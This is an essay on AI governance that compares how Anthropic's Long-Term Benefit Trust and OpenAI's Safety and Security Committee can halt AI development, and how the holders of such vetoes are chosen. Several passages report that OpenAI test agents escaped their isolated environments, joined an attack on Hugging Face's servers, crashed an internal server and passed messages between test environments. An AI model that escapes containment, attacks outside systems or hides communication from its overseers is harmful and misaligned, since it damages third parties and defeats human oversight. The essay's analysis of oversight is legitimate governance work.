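# Choosing and equipping the trustees who hold a veto over AI development

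## What a development veto is and what its holders need

A development veto is a formal power to stop an AI developer from training a model, using it internally or releasing it, even if its management wants to go ahead. Its holders may be directors of a foundation, members of a committee, or trustees, meaning people who hold legal power for, and owe duties to, a stated purpose or other people. Anthropic and OpenAI have come closest to creating a body with this power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) whose members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

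The argument for an outside check is that ordinary company law pushes boards towards financial returns, because stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic explained in 2023 that it thought this inadequate for AI because the technology could do great harm to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain over that harm, and the law had not yet adapted. The opposing worry is that a few unelected people would control a decision of enormous consequence. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that picking five people for Anthropic's trust was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

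### The veto and three weaker powers

A development veto must be a formal power, written into a charter, contract or trust agreement that somebody can enforce. A chief executive who decides to pause training is not using a veto, and neither is an outsider whose advice management happens to take.

The power to elect directors is broader than a veto but much slower to use. Suppose trustees who choose four of a company's seven directors learn that management is about to start a training run the trustees consider dangerous. They cannot order anyone to stop. They can make their case to the directors, who owe duties to the company and must use their own judgment. If the directors disagree, the trustees can remove them and find and elect replacements, but the new board must then meet and vote, and the chief executive must carry out its decision. The run could be over by then. However, a board majority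 can do things that a veto does not allow, such as hiring a chief executive who would never have proposed the run.

Advice has no legal force at all, though managers may heed an adviser whose goodwill they expect to need later.

A power to block release but not training looks much closer to a development veto, but it leaves the developer free to keep training the model and to use it in-house. That is a serious gap, because events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggest that unreleased models can hurt people outside the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, recounted how AI agents under test got out of their isolated environment and how around 700 of them took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack came out of training and testing, so a power to block release could not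 have prevented it. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it was not required. On July 4 agents crashed an internal server, and on July 7 the company resumed its cyber evaluations. Trustees could have intervened in either decision only if their power covered training and internal use.

### What happens when the holders are silent

Every veto needs a rule for what happens when its holders say nothing. Work either continues unless they object or stops unless they consent.

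The objection rule and the consent rule lead to different outcomes when a body is divided or short-handed. If five holders need a majority to act, one may be away while the other four split evenly over a new model. The same vote lets the work continue under the objection rule, because no majority has objected, but stops it under the consent rule, because no majority has consented.

The rules also differ in who has to do the work. If holders must object to stop a decision, they have to find out that it is coming, obtain the evidence and agree among themselves before it takes effect, and a management that wants to proceed gains by telling them little. If their consent is required, management has to bring the case to them and answer their questions, so the rule partly substitutes for a right to information.

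A consent rule has drawbacks, though. An idle body, or one with empty seats, can halt the company by accident, and people whose approval is always required may start giving it automatically. The rule also needs a list of the acts that require consent. Releases are easy to list because each is a distinct event. Training is harder because developers constantly start, interrupt, resume and modify runs, so the rule would need some threshold of computing power or capability at which work must wait for consent.

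An intermediate form is notice with a waiting period, in which management announces its plan, waits a fixed number of days and proceeds if nobody has intervened. The California Attorney General (2025) obtained something like this in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed in October 2025. OpenAI's foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company or in the company's mission. The memorandum sets no such period for training runs.

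### Three legal devices

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters state a public purpose. Their directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. This legal form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not require it, so a director who votes to halt a dangerous model and one who votes to continue developing it may both be acting within the law. As Anthropic conceded in 2023, the form also does not make directors answerable to the public.

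A purpose trust is a trust that serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can take a negligent trustee to court. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do this, so the trust document must say who can enforce it. The LTBT is a purpose trust, and its purpose is the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI's foundation is a nonprofit corporation, so enforcement falls to Delaware's attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity.

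A special voting share carries control but little or no money. A company creates a separate class of stock, issues perhaps a single share of it, and writes into its charter what the holder may do. The holder might elect some directors or have the right to refuse certain transactions. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic drew up five classes of common stock for its November 2026 stock-market listing and offered only one of them for sale.

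### What Anthropic's trust can do

The LTBT holds the only share of Class T stock, which lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. At first the trustees could not elect a majority. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had served as the company's outside counsel, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) a power that the trustees would acquire over time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, specifies that Class T stock has no economic rights and no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate share, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general vote, which decides who fills the other three board seats.

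Anthropic's prospectus does not show that the trust has a direct power to block important decisions, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had credited it with that authority four days before the filing. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic explicitly denied in the prospectus that the trustees have any authority over day-to-day management or the setting of strategy. Besides their directors, the trustees have a right to advance notice of certain acts. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to lobby the board but no power to refuse.

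Even the board majority was weaker in practice than on paper shortly before the listing. In early October 2026, by loops's count, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The charter at the time let the chief executive, one of the others, break a tie. If the trust's directors had all voted to stop a model and the rest had voted to continue, the model would have gone ahead.

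The board has its own safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, named its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills. The trustees' appointees are therefore well placed to hear about a dangerous model, but the trustees cannot instruct them as directors. It is also unclear who at Anthropic makes the final decision on releasing such a model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

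Anthropic described the Long-Term Benefit Trust in July 2026 as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. To the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the trust looked like a body for good governance and not one for AI safety. On the formal powers alone, Mowshowitz's description seems more accurate, because the trustees are a check on who oversees development and only indirectly on development itself.

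### What OpenAI's committee can do

The SSC has a power over models that the LTBT lacks. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, it can require OpenAI to take measures against a risk, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. As Stokel-Walker described, an advisory group inside the company assesses each model, and the chief executive or his designee decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision. This is the objection rule, under which a release goes ahead unless the SSC steps in.

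The memorandum also has a clause closer to the consent rule. OpenAI's company and its foundation were to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions that relate to safety and security. If starting a large training run counts as such an action, the committee has something near a veto over training. The committee's remit covers "model development and deployment", which supports that reading. But the only halt the memorandum names is a halt to a release. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the approval right extends.

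There is some evidence that the SSC has used this power. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data before a final review had also delayed a model on other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. If a release in practice waits for the committee's final review, then an unanswered question delays it just as an objection would, and OpenAI has moved towards a consent rule whatever the contract provides. Kolter did not say when or why the two requested delays occurred, so his testimony is weak evidence of how the committee would fare in a serious dispute.

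The foundation stands behind the committee, and its board appoints and can remove every director of the company. This is more power than the LTBT has, although nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The company also needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of corporate action, including changing the company's mission, selling material assets and creating new stock with votes on directors. This consent rule is explicit, but none of the six actions involves training or releasing a model.

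Anthropic's directors must also balance the public purpose against stockholders' interests when deciding whether to stop, whereas OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The same rule applies to members of the SSC. A veto holder at OpenAI therefore has a stronger legal basis for halting a profitable model than a director at Anthropic.

### The pauses of 2026

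Neither body, then, has a plain veto over training. Both developers still interrupted or delayed training in 2026. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was slowing its work, after the Hugging Face attack and as its model Astra approached the level of cyberattack ability that the company classes as critical. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. It paused again from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

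Company management announced all three pauses. Nobody appears to have reported that the SSC or the LTBT ordered any of them, though either may have applied pressure privately. OpenAI did give the SSC oversight of its investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop training for a while and survive, but poor evidence about vetoes, because a veto matters only when management wants to carry on. A management that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it likes.

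### How a holder can fail

Even with full legal power, the holders of a veto may not know what is going on. OpenAI itself took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and it is not public whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes. To address this, the holders need information rights, which are enforceable rights to receive documents, data, test results and advance notice of decisions.

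Veto holders can have information without understanding what it means. An OpenAI team noticed as early as May 2026 that agents from separate test environments were leaving each other messages, but missed the significance. Part-time outsiders with the same logs would probably have done no better. Expertise requirements, staff who work for the holders, and independent evaluations are meant to help with this. Evaluations test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

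Some holders will understand the situation and still not want to act. They may own shares, owe their seat to the chief executive, or fear the conflict. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker, of the directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Financial disinterest, meaning that holders have no stake in the company's success, removes the profit motive, and appointment by people outside the company weakens loyalty to the chief executive. Both requirements are hard to reconcile with the need for expertise, since many of the people who know most about training large models work for the developers or own stock in them.

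A willing holder can also act wrongly, by halting a harmless model or by stopping a dangerous one but explaining the decision so badly that nobody accepts it. Such mistakes harm safety too, if Anthropic was right in 2023 that its safety research depends on building frontier models and on commercial success. Expertise and clear duties reduce the risk. So does an override, a procedure that lets others reverse the decision, strip the body of its powers or dissolve it. But people who dislike a correct decision can also use the override.

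A holder can also make the right decision and still be overruled or removed. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted him out left. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Defences against this include fixed terms, removal only for listed causes, a high threshold for any override, and lawyers and public backing for holders who act.

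They do less to stop managers from bypassing the veto quietly. Managers can avoid a committee that oversees only safety and security by classing a decision as commercial, and a veto over releases does not cover a model that stays in-house. The committee's remit can also shrink. OpenAI's foundation must give the California Attorney General advance notice of a material change to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent. The defence against these moves is a precise written list of the acts the veto covers, including training and internal use.

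## Who appoints the trustees

Someone who wants the veto holders to decide differently can try to change the rules, which is usually slow and public, or can fill the next vacancy with a person more likely to agree with them. The founders therefore have to decide who appoints the first trustees and who appoints their successors, and they can give these two jobs to different people.

### Ways of filling a seat

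Under self-perpetuation, the sitting trustees elect their successors. Many charities, universities and hospitals work this way, and so does the board of OpenAI's foundation. Under external appointment, the trustees are chosen by people or institutions outside both the trustees' own body and the company, such as a minister, a court or an academy of sciences.

The power to appoint trustees can also be shared. One body can nominate and another confirm, as when the US president nominates a judge and the Senate votes. The nominating body normally has more power, because it decides which candidates the other can consider. If an AI company could put forward three names for each vacancy, it would have little to fear from the outsiders who chose among them. Seats can also be reserved for particular groups. In a body of five, staff might fill one seat and a group of universities another, though the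 other three members could still outvote them. Staff can also elect the whole body. They know the company better than any outsider does, but at an AI developer they usually own stock in it.

The first members are a special problem because there are no existing members to elect them. Facebook (now Meta) faced this when it created its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed decisions about what users may post. The company picked four co-chairs, who then worked with it to choose the remaining members, and the first 20 took up their posts in 2020. This gave the company less control than choosing all 20 itself, but it had still picked the people who helped select the rest.

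### How Anthropic fills its trust

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of the LTBT in 2023, after a year-long search. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, according to Morley and colleagues, who compared the method to the way a hospital's directors choose their successors. Only the trustees vote, however. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so the other trustees also decide every year whether to keep that member.

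Consultation seems to involve the founders personally. When Richard Fontaine joined the trust in 2025, he mentioned in Anthropic's announcement his conversations with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, as well as with the trust's own team. One would expect a candidate to meet the people running the company, but outsiders cannot tell whether the founders have ever talked the trustees out of a candidate.

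Outsiders also could not check the full rule in the weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing. loops noted in early October 2026 that the trust agreement was not public and might contain further rules on selecting trustees. An unpublished voting agreement might also bind the trustees in their choice of directors. Two weeks later, Bilanz still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

By then, only one of the five trustees chosen by Anthropic's board remained, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah. The trustees had elected Ben Bernanke in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and Christopher Stubbs in October. One seat was still empty. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, traced the vacancy to August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left after about seven months as a trustee to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A company can create vacancies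 by offering trustees good jobs, even if it has no say in who replaces them, though nothing suggests that Anthropic hired Cuéllar to get him off the trust.

The trustees have been slow to fill seats on the company's board too. Jay Kreps, a director they had elected, resigned in May 2026, and loops complained in October that they had not yet replaced him. A little-discussed weakness of self-perpetuation is that if the members leave a seat empty, no one else has the job of filling it.

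Anthropic has added a mixed form of appointment for one of those board seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch article, explained that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trustees nominate that person, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can withhold approval and put the question to an employee vote. KSL reported that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Anthropic can allow this because Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by a single holder from the usual requirement that the nominating committee be independent.

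The founders' votes decide three of the seven seats, and the trustees fill three without challenge. This clause covers the seventh, the designated director, so Anthropic's staff could decide which side has the majority in a dispute between the founders and the trustees. Mowshowitz may have had this partly in mind when he read the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The clause lets the founders block a nominee they don't want if staff agree, but the trustees still make the nomination.

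Kevin Frazier's description of the trust as a gamble on character fits this arrangement, because so much depends on a few people who then choose their successors. He also told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in picking the first trustees might help preserve the company's mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

### The case for letting trustees choose their successors

The main argument for self-perpetuation is that it stops outsiders from packing the body. It has three premises:

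1. At some point, somebody with a great deal to gain will want the trustees to decide differently.
2. The easiest lawful way to change a body's decisions is to change its members.
3. If only the trustees can fill vacancies, nobody else can change the members in this way.

The first premise is hard to dispute for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The second is usually true, though it depends on how hard it is for the company to use its override. The third is weak because it assumes that whoever has the legal right to choose can also do so in practice.

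In November 2023, OpenAI's board appointed its own members, and investors and employees had no vote. Yet after the board dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave and, as Stokel-Walker recounted, investors also applied huge pressure. Within five days the directors had agreed to a new board that kept only one of the four who had voted him out. The outgoing directors formally chose their successors, as the rules required, but they negotiated the choice with Altman.

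Probably no appointment rule would have survived a threat by nearly the whole workforce to walk out. Still, an outside appointer, such as a court or an academy, would have had no reason to settle by the weekend, whereas the directors were exhausted, under personal attack and bargaining over their own seats.

The other argument for self-perpetuation is that sitting trustees can choose successors who understand the mission. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and trustees have to work out what that requires in practice, such as whether to halt a particular model. People who have spent years doing this know what the job demands and can look for it in a candidate, whereas a minister who fills a seat every few years has only a CV and some interviews to go on.

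This works only if members stay long enough to learn something worth passing on. In late October 2026, Shah was the only LTBT trustee who had served for more than a year and a half. Members also pass on their own reading of the mission and any habits that have made their lives easier. A body that has never opposed management may well look for new members who are unlikely to oppose it either.

### The case against

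Critics of letting trustees choose their own successors worry first about drift. Each group picks people slightly different from itself. Since nobody outside compares the result with the original purpose, these differences can add up over several rounds until the trustees care about something else.

The LTBT's short history is only suggestive here. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on AI alignment, and none of the four trustees in October 2026 came from that field. But Mowshowitz wrote that the trust "continues to" look like something other than an AI safety body, which implies that it had not changed much. The trustees may also have broadened their membership on purpose. Anthropic explained Fontaine's selection by saying that AI would reshape far more than technology and business.

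Defenders of self-perpetuation can also point out that outside appointers' views change. A government's view of AI can reverse after one election, and its appointees will reflect the change as soon as seats fall vacant. The views of self-perpetuating bodies probably change more slowly, but slow change is harder to notice, and nobody has the job of correcting it.

Trustees may also think too much alike, because people tend to nominate those they know and trust. A small group with similar friends is likely to miss the same things. Several of the LTBT's first trustees had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, as did many of Anthropic's early staff and backers. The industry as a whole has few obvious candidates. Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

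Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Later trustees include a former central banker and an astrophysicist, so letting trustees choose their successors seems to have widened the range of backgrounds in this case. An outside appointer would also face the shortage of people who understand frontier AI and do not depend on a developer for their living. Trustees can look beyond their own circle without giving up their vote on appointments, for example by advertising vacancies or asking an outside panel to draw up the shortlist.

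Lack of accountability seems the hardest objection to answer. If LTBT trustees do their job badly, nobody outside the trust can decline to reappoint them. Morley and colleagues identified the trust's legal enforcers as the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough, but these are the parties a veto is supposed to restrain. Members of the public, who would suffer most from a dangerous model, have no right to enforce the trust.

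Trustees could publish their reasons for each appointment, list whom they consulted and record any objection from the company without letting anyone else choose a trustee. The usual argument against making trustees answerable to somebody is that it gives that person power over them, which is why countries give judges secure tenure. This is a good reason not to let an outsider refuse reappointment, but a poor reason not to make trustees explain themselves. Anthropic's announcements of new trustees include a description of the person's career and praise from the founders, but not the names of the other candidates.

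### The Scott Trust and the sale of the Observer

British newspapers have a longer record with trustees. John Scott, who had inherited the *Manchester Guardian*, gave his shares to trustees in 1936 so that neither death duties nor a buyer could end the paper's independence. In 2008 a company, the Scott Trust Limited, replaced the original trust. It owns Guardian Media Group, which publishes the *Guardian*, and its purpose is to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity.

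The Scott Trust's directors choose their own successors. Some places go to the *Guardian*'s editor, the media group's chief executive, a journalist from the staff and, usually, a member of the Scott family. The directors appoint the editor more openly. In 2015 they let the staff vote on the candidates and guaranteed the winner a place on the final shortlist. Katharine Viner won more than half of the first-preference votes, and the trust gave her the job.

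The sale of the *Observer* put this body at odds with its own journalists. The group had owned the Sunday paper since 1993. In September 2024 it announced talks to sell the paper to Tortoise Media, a small news company co-founded by James Harding, a former editor of *The Times*. Management argued that the *Observer* needed investment and that the *Guardian*'s future lay in its digital and international business. The staff replied that the *Observer*'s journalists would lose the protection of the trust's endowment, then worth about £1.3 billion, and would depend on a young company that had yet to make a profit. They also felt that the trust was breaking its commitment to look after the paper.

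More than nine in ten of those voting in a National Union of Journalists ballot supported a strike. Journalists at both papers walked out for two days from December 4, in their first strike for more than 50 years. On December 6 the Scott Trust approved the sale in principle. A second strike the following week did not stop the sale of the *Observer*, which was completed in April 2025. The trust kept some influence by taking a 9% stake in Tortoise and investing £5 million in it.

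The episode is good evidence that a self-perpetuating body can hold to a decision under intense pressure. The Scott Trust's directors did not owe their seats to the strikers. If the staff had elected the whole board, the sale would almost certainly have failed. OpenAI's staff had no vote either, but they could destroy the company by leaving, and the directors gave in.

The sale of the *Observer* is weaker evidence that the trust drifted from its purpose. The trust's stated purpose protects the *Guardian* and does not name the *Observer*, so directors who thought the sale would strengthen the *Guardian* could approve it in good conscience. Many of the strikers thought the directors had forgotten what the trust was for. Trustees with a veto over AI development would also be in a different position, because their task would be to resist the managers, whereas the Scott Trust agreed with its managers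 and resisted its staff.

The case is also relevant to election by staff, who may be good guardians of a mission at a newspaper but much less reliable ones at an AI developer, at least while they hold stock. The *Guardian*'s journalists had no shares that would gain from the sale, and many of them went without pay to oppose it. OpenAI's employees in 2023 were about to sell some of their stock at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. This conflict of interest counts against the employee vote on Anthropic's designated director. The special shares that carry the vote have no economic rights, according to Anthropic's prospectus, but staff still have a financial interest in the ordinary shares they own.

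### The Reuters Founders Share Company and the Thomson family

Reuters, the news agency, gave outsiders a much larger role. When it sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a single Founders Share to a separate company, the Reuters Founders Share Company. That company's directors act as trustees of principles dating from 1941, the first of which is that Reuters must never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. To enforce this principle, Reuters' constitution barred any shareholder from holding 15% or more, and the Founders Share could outvote all other shares if somebody tried to take control.

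A nomination committee proposes directors for the Founders Share Company, and the sitting directors appoint them. Two of the committee's members are judges of the European Court of Human Rights, who help to assess whether candidates are suitable. Others represent press associations in several countries, Reuters' parent company and the Founders Share Company itself. This mixed form gives outsiders a strong say in who is considered, so neither a government nor a shareholder could pack the board without winning over judges and journalists from several countries.

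In May 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson agreed to buy Reuters for nearly £9 billion. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined business, more than three times the limit. The merger needed the trustees' consent, and they exempted Woodbridge from the limit for as long as the Thomson family controlled it. In return, Woodbridge agreed to vote as the Founders Share Company directed on any matter that the trustees thought threatened the principles. Pehr Gyllenhammar, who chaired the trustees, defended the decision by arguing that the future of Reuters came before the principles, which would mean nothing if the company were too weak to survive alone. The merger closed in April 2008.

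Critics can fairly call this the failure of a veto. The trustees had one plain numerical limit to enforce, and they let an outside buyer exceed it, even though eminent outsiders had carefully selected them. But the trustees may have made a sound judgment. Reuters had been through some bad years, its own board recommended the deal, and the trustees obtained a binding promise in exchange for waiving the limit. Few people would say that the Thomson family has since turned Reuters into its mouthpiece.

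The Scott Trust picks its own members and the Reuters trustees rely on an outside committee for theirs, yet both approved a large transaction after management had argued that the institution's future depended on it. Two cases are weak evidence, particularly since both are famous because the trustees said yes, but they give some reason to doubt that a better appointment rule would by itself produce trustees who are willing to refuse.

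AI developers will use the same argument. A company that wants to train a dangerous model can tell its trustees that it will lose all influence over how the industry develops if it falls behind. Trustees who cannot test that claim for themselves will find it hard to reject, whoever appointed them.

### Governments, courts, academies and citizens

Outside appointment has been proposed for AI companies more often than it has been tried. In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for people across much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI has never held such an election. Electing a board this way would answer the complaint about accountability better than any other idea, but nobody has explained how to run a worldwide vote for a company's board, or how to stop well-funded campaigns and hostile states from deciding it.

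Governments are the most obvious choice to appoint trustees, since they already represent the public and can consult classified intelligence. For example, when the US government allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel in June 2025, it took a single "golden share" that lets the president appoint one director and block certain acts, such as moving the company's headquarters or shifting production abroad. A government could ask for a similar share in an AI developer and attach a veto over training to it.

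A government that appoints the trustees may want the wrong thing, and its role also affects how other countries interpret the trustees' decisions. Norway's parliament appoints the committee that awards the Nobel Peace Prize. When the committee honoured the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2010, the Norwegian government insisted that it had played no part, but China froze relations for six years. If a US government appointed the trustees of an American AI company, Chinese officials would probably treat the trustees' decisions as American policy, whether they halted training or let it continue.

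Courts could also appoint trustees. Judges are used to choosing between candidates on stated criteria, and their own posts seldom depend on the outcome. In ordinary trust law, they already appoint a trustee when nobody else can or will, under the maxim that a trust does not fail for want of a trustee. But they know little about AI, they act slowly, and many would resist routinely staffing a company, so they would do better as a backstop. A trust agreement could provide that a court, or a retired judge named in the agreement, fills any seat that has been empty for 90 days. This would give the trustees a reason to fill seats quickly and prevent anyone from weakening the body by letting it shrink.

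Denmark has a successful precedent for having universities or academies appoint trustees. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876. It is an industrial foundation, meaning one that owns or controls a business, and it controls the Carlsberg company through its votes. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's directors from among its own members, so scholars have controlled one of the world's largest brewers for well over a century. An academy has no shares to protect and is likely to outlast any chief executive. It can also judge technical ability better than a minister.

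An academy would find it harder to stay independent when appointing trustees for AI than for a brewery, though. University researchers take money and computing power from the leading AI developers, and some move back and forth between universities and these companies. A group of institutions in several countries would be harder to capture than one, provided that no single company funds most of them.

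Citizens' panels are the least familiar option. Organisers select perhaps a hundred people by lot to roughly match the population, pay them for their time, and have them question experts before deciding. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair considered Ireland's abortion law before the 2018 referendum. Aviv Ovadya, who studies technology and democracy, has proposed that governments and AI companies put contested questions about AI to such panels. Anthropic ran a more modest experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asking about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. The participants had no say in who oversees the company.

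A panel could meet for a few weekends, interview candidates and choose a trustee to hold the veto, rather than hold it itself. Nobody knows in advance who will be on the panel, which makes it difficult to bribe or lobby, and it dissolves before anyone can punish it. Nomination is again the weak point, because the company could largely determine the outcome if it drew up the list of candidates or picked the experts. An independent secretariat would have to do both.

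### When the appointer wants more speed

Suppose a government has the power to appoint the trustees and wants the developer to go faster. It may fear that a rival country will get ahead, or it may want the tax revenue or a new model for its armed forces. But the trustees believe the next training run is unsafe.

All of this is plausible. In January 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to review and undo measures taken under Joe Biden's AI policy that might hold back American leadership in the field. The next month he dismissed the trustees Biden had appointed to the Kennedy Center, the national arts centre in Washington, and replaced them. The new board then elected him chair. Although this did not involve AI, it showed how quickly a president who controls appointments and removals can take control of an apparently independent board.

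How fast a government could neutralise an AI veto depends on how long trustees serve and whether it can dismiss them. If five trustees serve staggered five-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year. A new administration that fills every vacancy would have three appointees, a majority, in its third year. If it could also dismiss trustees, it could install a majority in about a day.

Suppose instead that the government fills only two reserved seats and the body needs three votes to act. Under an objection rule, where work goes ahead unless the trustees stop it, the other three must all vote to halt, so the government wins if one of them is ill or undecided. Under a consent rule, where work waits for approval, the government must persuade one of the three to vote in favour. Reserved seats for a government are therefore much safer under a consent rule.

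The strongest point in favour of a self-perpetuating body is that the government has no seats on it. The government would have to press the company instead, through contracts, export licences or the threat of regulation, though this pressure can still reach the trustees indirectly. At Anthropic, the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about every new trustee, and a chief executive who fears losing government business may start to favour candidates who would accommodate the government.

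A trustee who stops one company from training a model has not overruled the law, any more than a director does by declining to build a factory. This matters when voters have chosen leaders who want rapid progress, because it is then not obvious why five unelected people should be able to prevent it. A government that thinks the model is essential can still make its case to the trustees, turn to another developer, or ask the legislature for power to compel the work. Each of these is more open than quietly replacing the trustees who objected.

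A private veto adds the most protection when the government is not restraining the industry, but government appointees are least likely to use it then. A government that wants developers to slow down can regulate them directly and has little need for trustees. So it seems wise to keep the executive branch from filling a majority of seats, and probably from filling any.

Other outsiders could still appoint the trustees. Several academies and courts in different countries could each fill one seat, which would partly answer the complaint about accountability and leave no single government with a majority. Appointments would be slower, however, and if Reuters is a guide, the trustees' eminence would not guarantee that they would say no. The arrangement would also fail if the wrong people could dismiss trustees. The Kennedy Center's trustees were dismissed despite having six-year terms.

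## What trustees must know

A veto over AI development calls for four kinds of competence. The first is enough technical knowledge of how developers train and test models to question a result. The second is judgement of catastrophic risk, which is the ability to weigh a small chance of enormous harm against a large and certain financial loss, such as that from delaying a profitable product by a year. The third is knowledge of the developer's business, including its finances, its rivals and its managers' habits. The fourth is crisis experience, gained by making hard-to-reverse decisions within days and on poor information.

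Hardly anyone has all four, so a body has to spread them among its members or hire staff to fill the gaps.

### What staff can supply

Knowledge of the business is the easiest kind to hire. If management claims that a three-month pause would ruin the company, an accountant with access to the books can check. Staff can also do most of the technical work, including reading test logs and rerunning experiments. But trustees who know nothing about machine learning will struggle to tell good technical staff from bad, or to notice that nobody has run an important test. So some trustees need to know enough about machine learning to argue with their own experts.

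Trustees have to judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable, because that is what they vote on. Staff might estimate a 2% chance that a model would help somebody kill thousands of people, but the trustees still have to decide whether 2% is too much. Advisers also can't easily make up for trustees' lack of crisis experience. A lawyer can draft a plan for a weekend when most of the employees threaten to resign, but the trustees have to stick to it.

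People can handle a crisis well without having foreseen it. Ben Bernanke, now a trustee of the LTBT, chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and quickly improvised rescue measures. But he had underestimated the danger beforehand, despite being a leading scholar of financial crises. In March 2007 he told Congress that the problems in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained.

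### Who has served on Anthropic's trust

Nine people had served on the LTBT by late October 2026.

| Trustee | Main position on joining | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | 2023 | April 2024 |
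| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruism charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment and former California judge | January 2026 | August 2026 |
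| Ben Bernanke | Economist at the Brookings Institution | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving |

Matheny and Christiano were the only trustees known for work on AI risk, although in 2023 Morley and colleagues described the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. Both men had left by the spring of 2024, Matheny to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work and Christiano to take a government job. The trust then consisted of three charity executives for more than a year. In that time it elected Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board.

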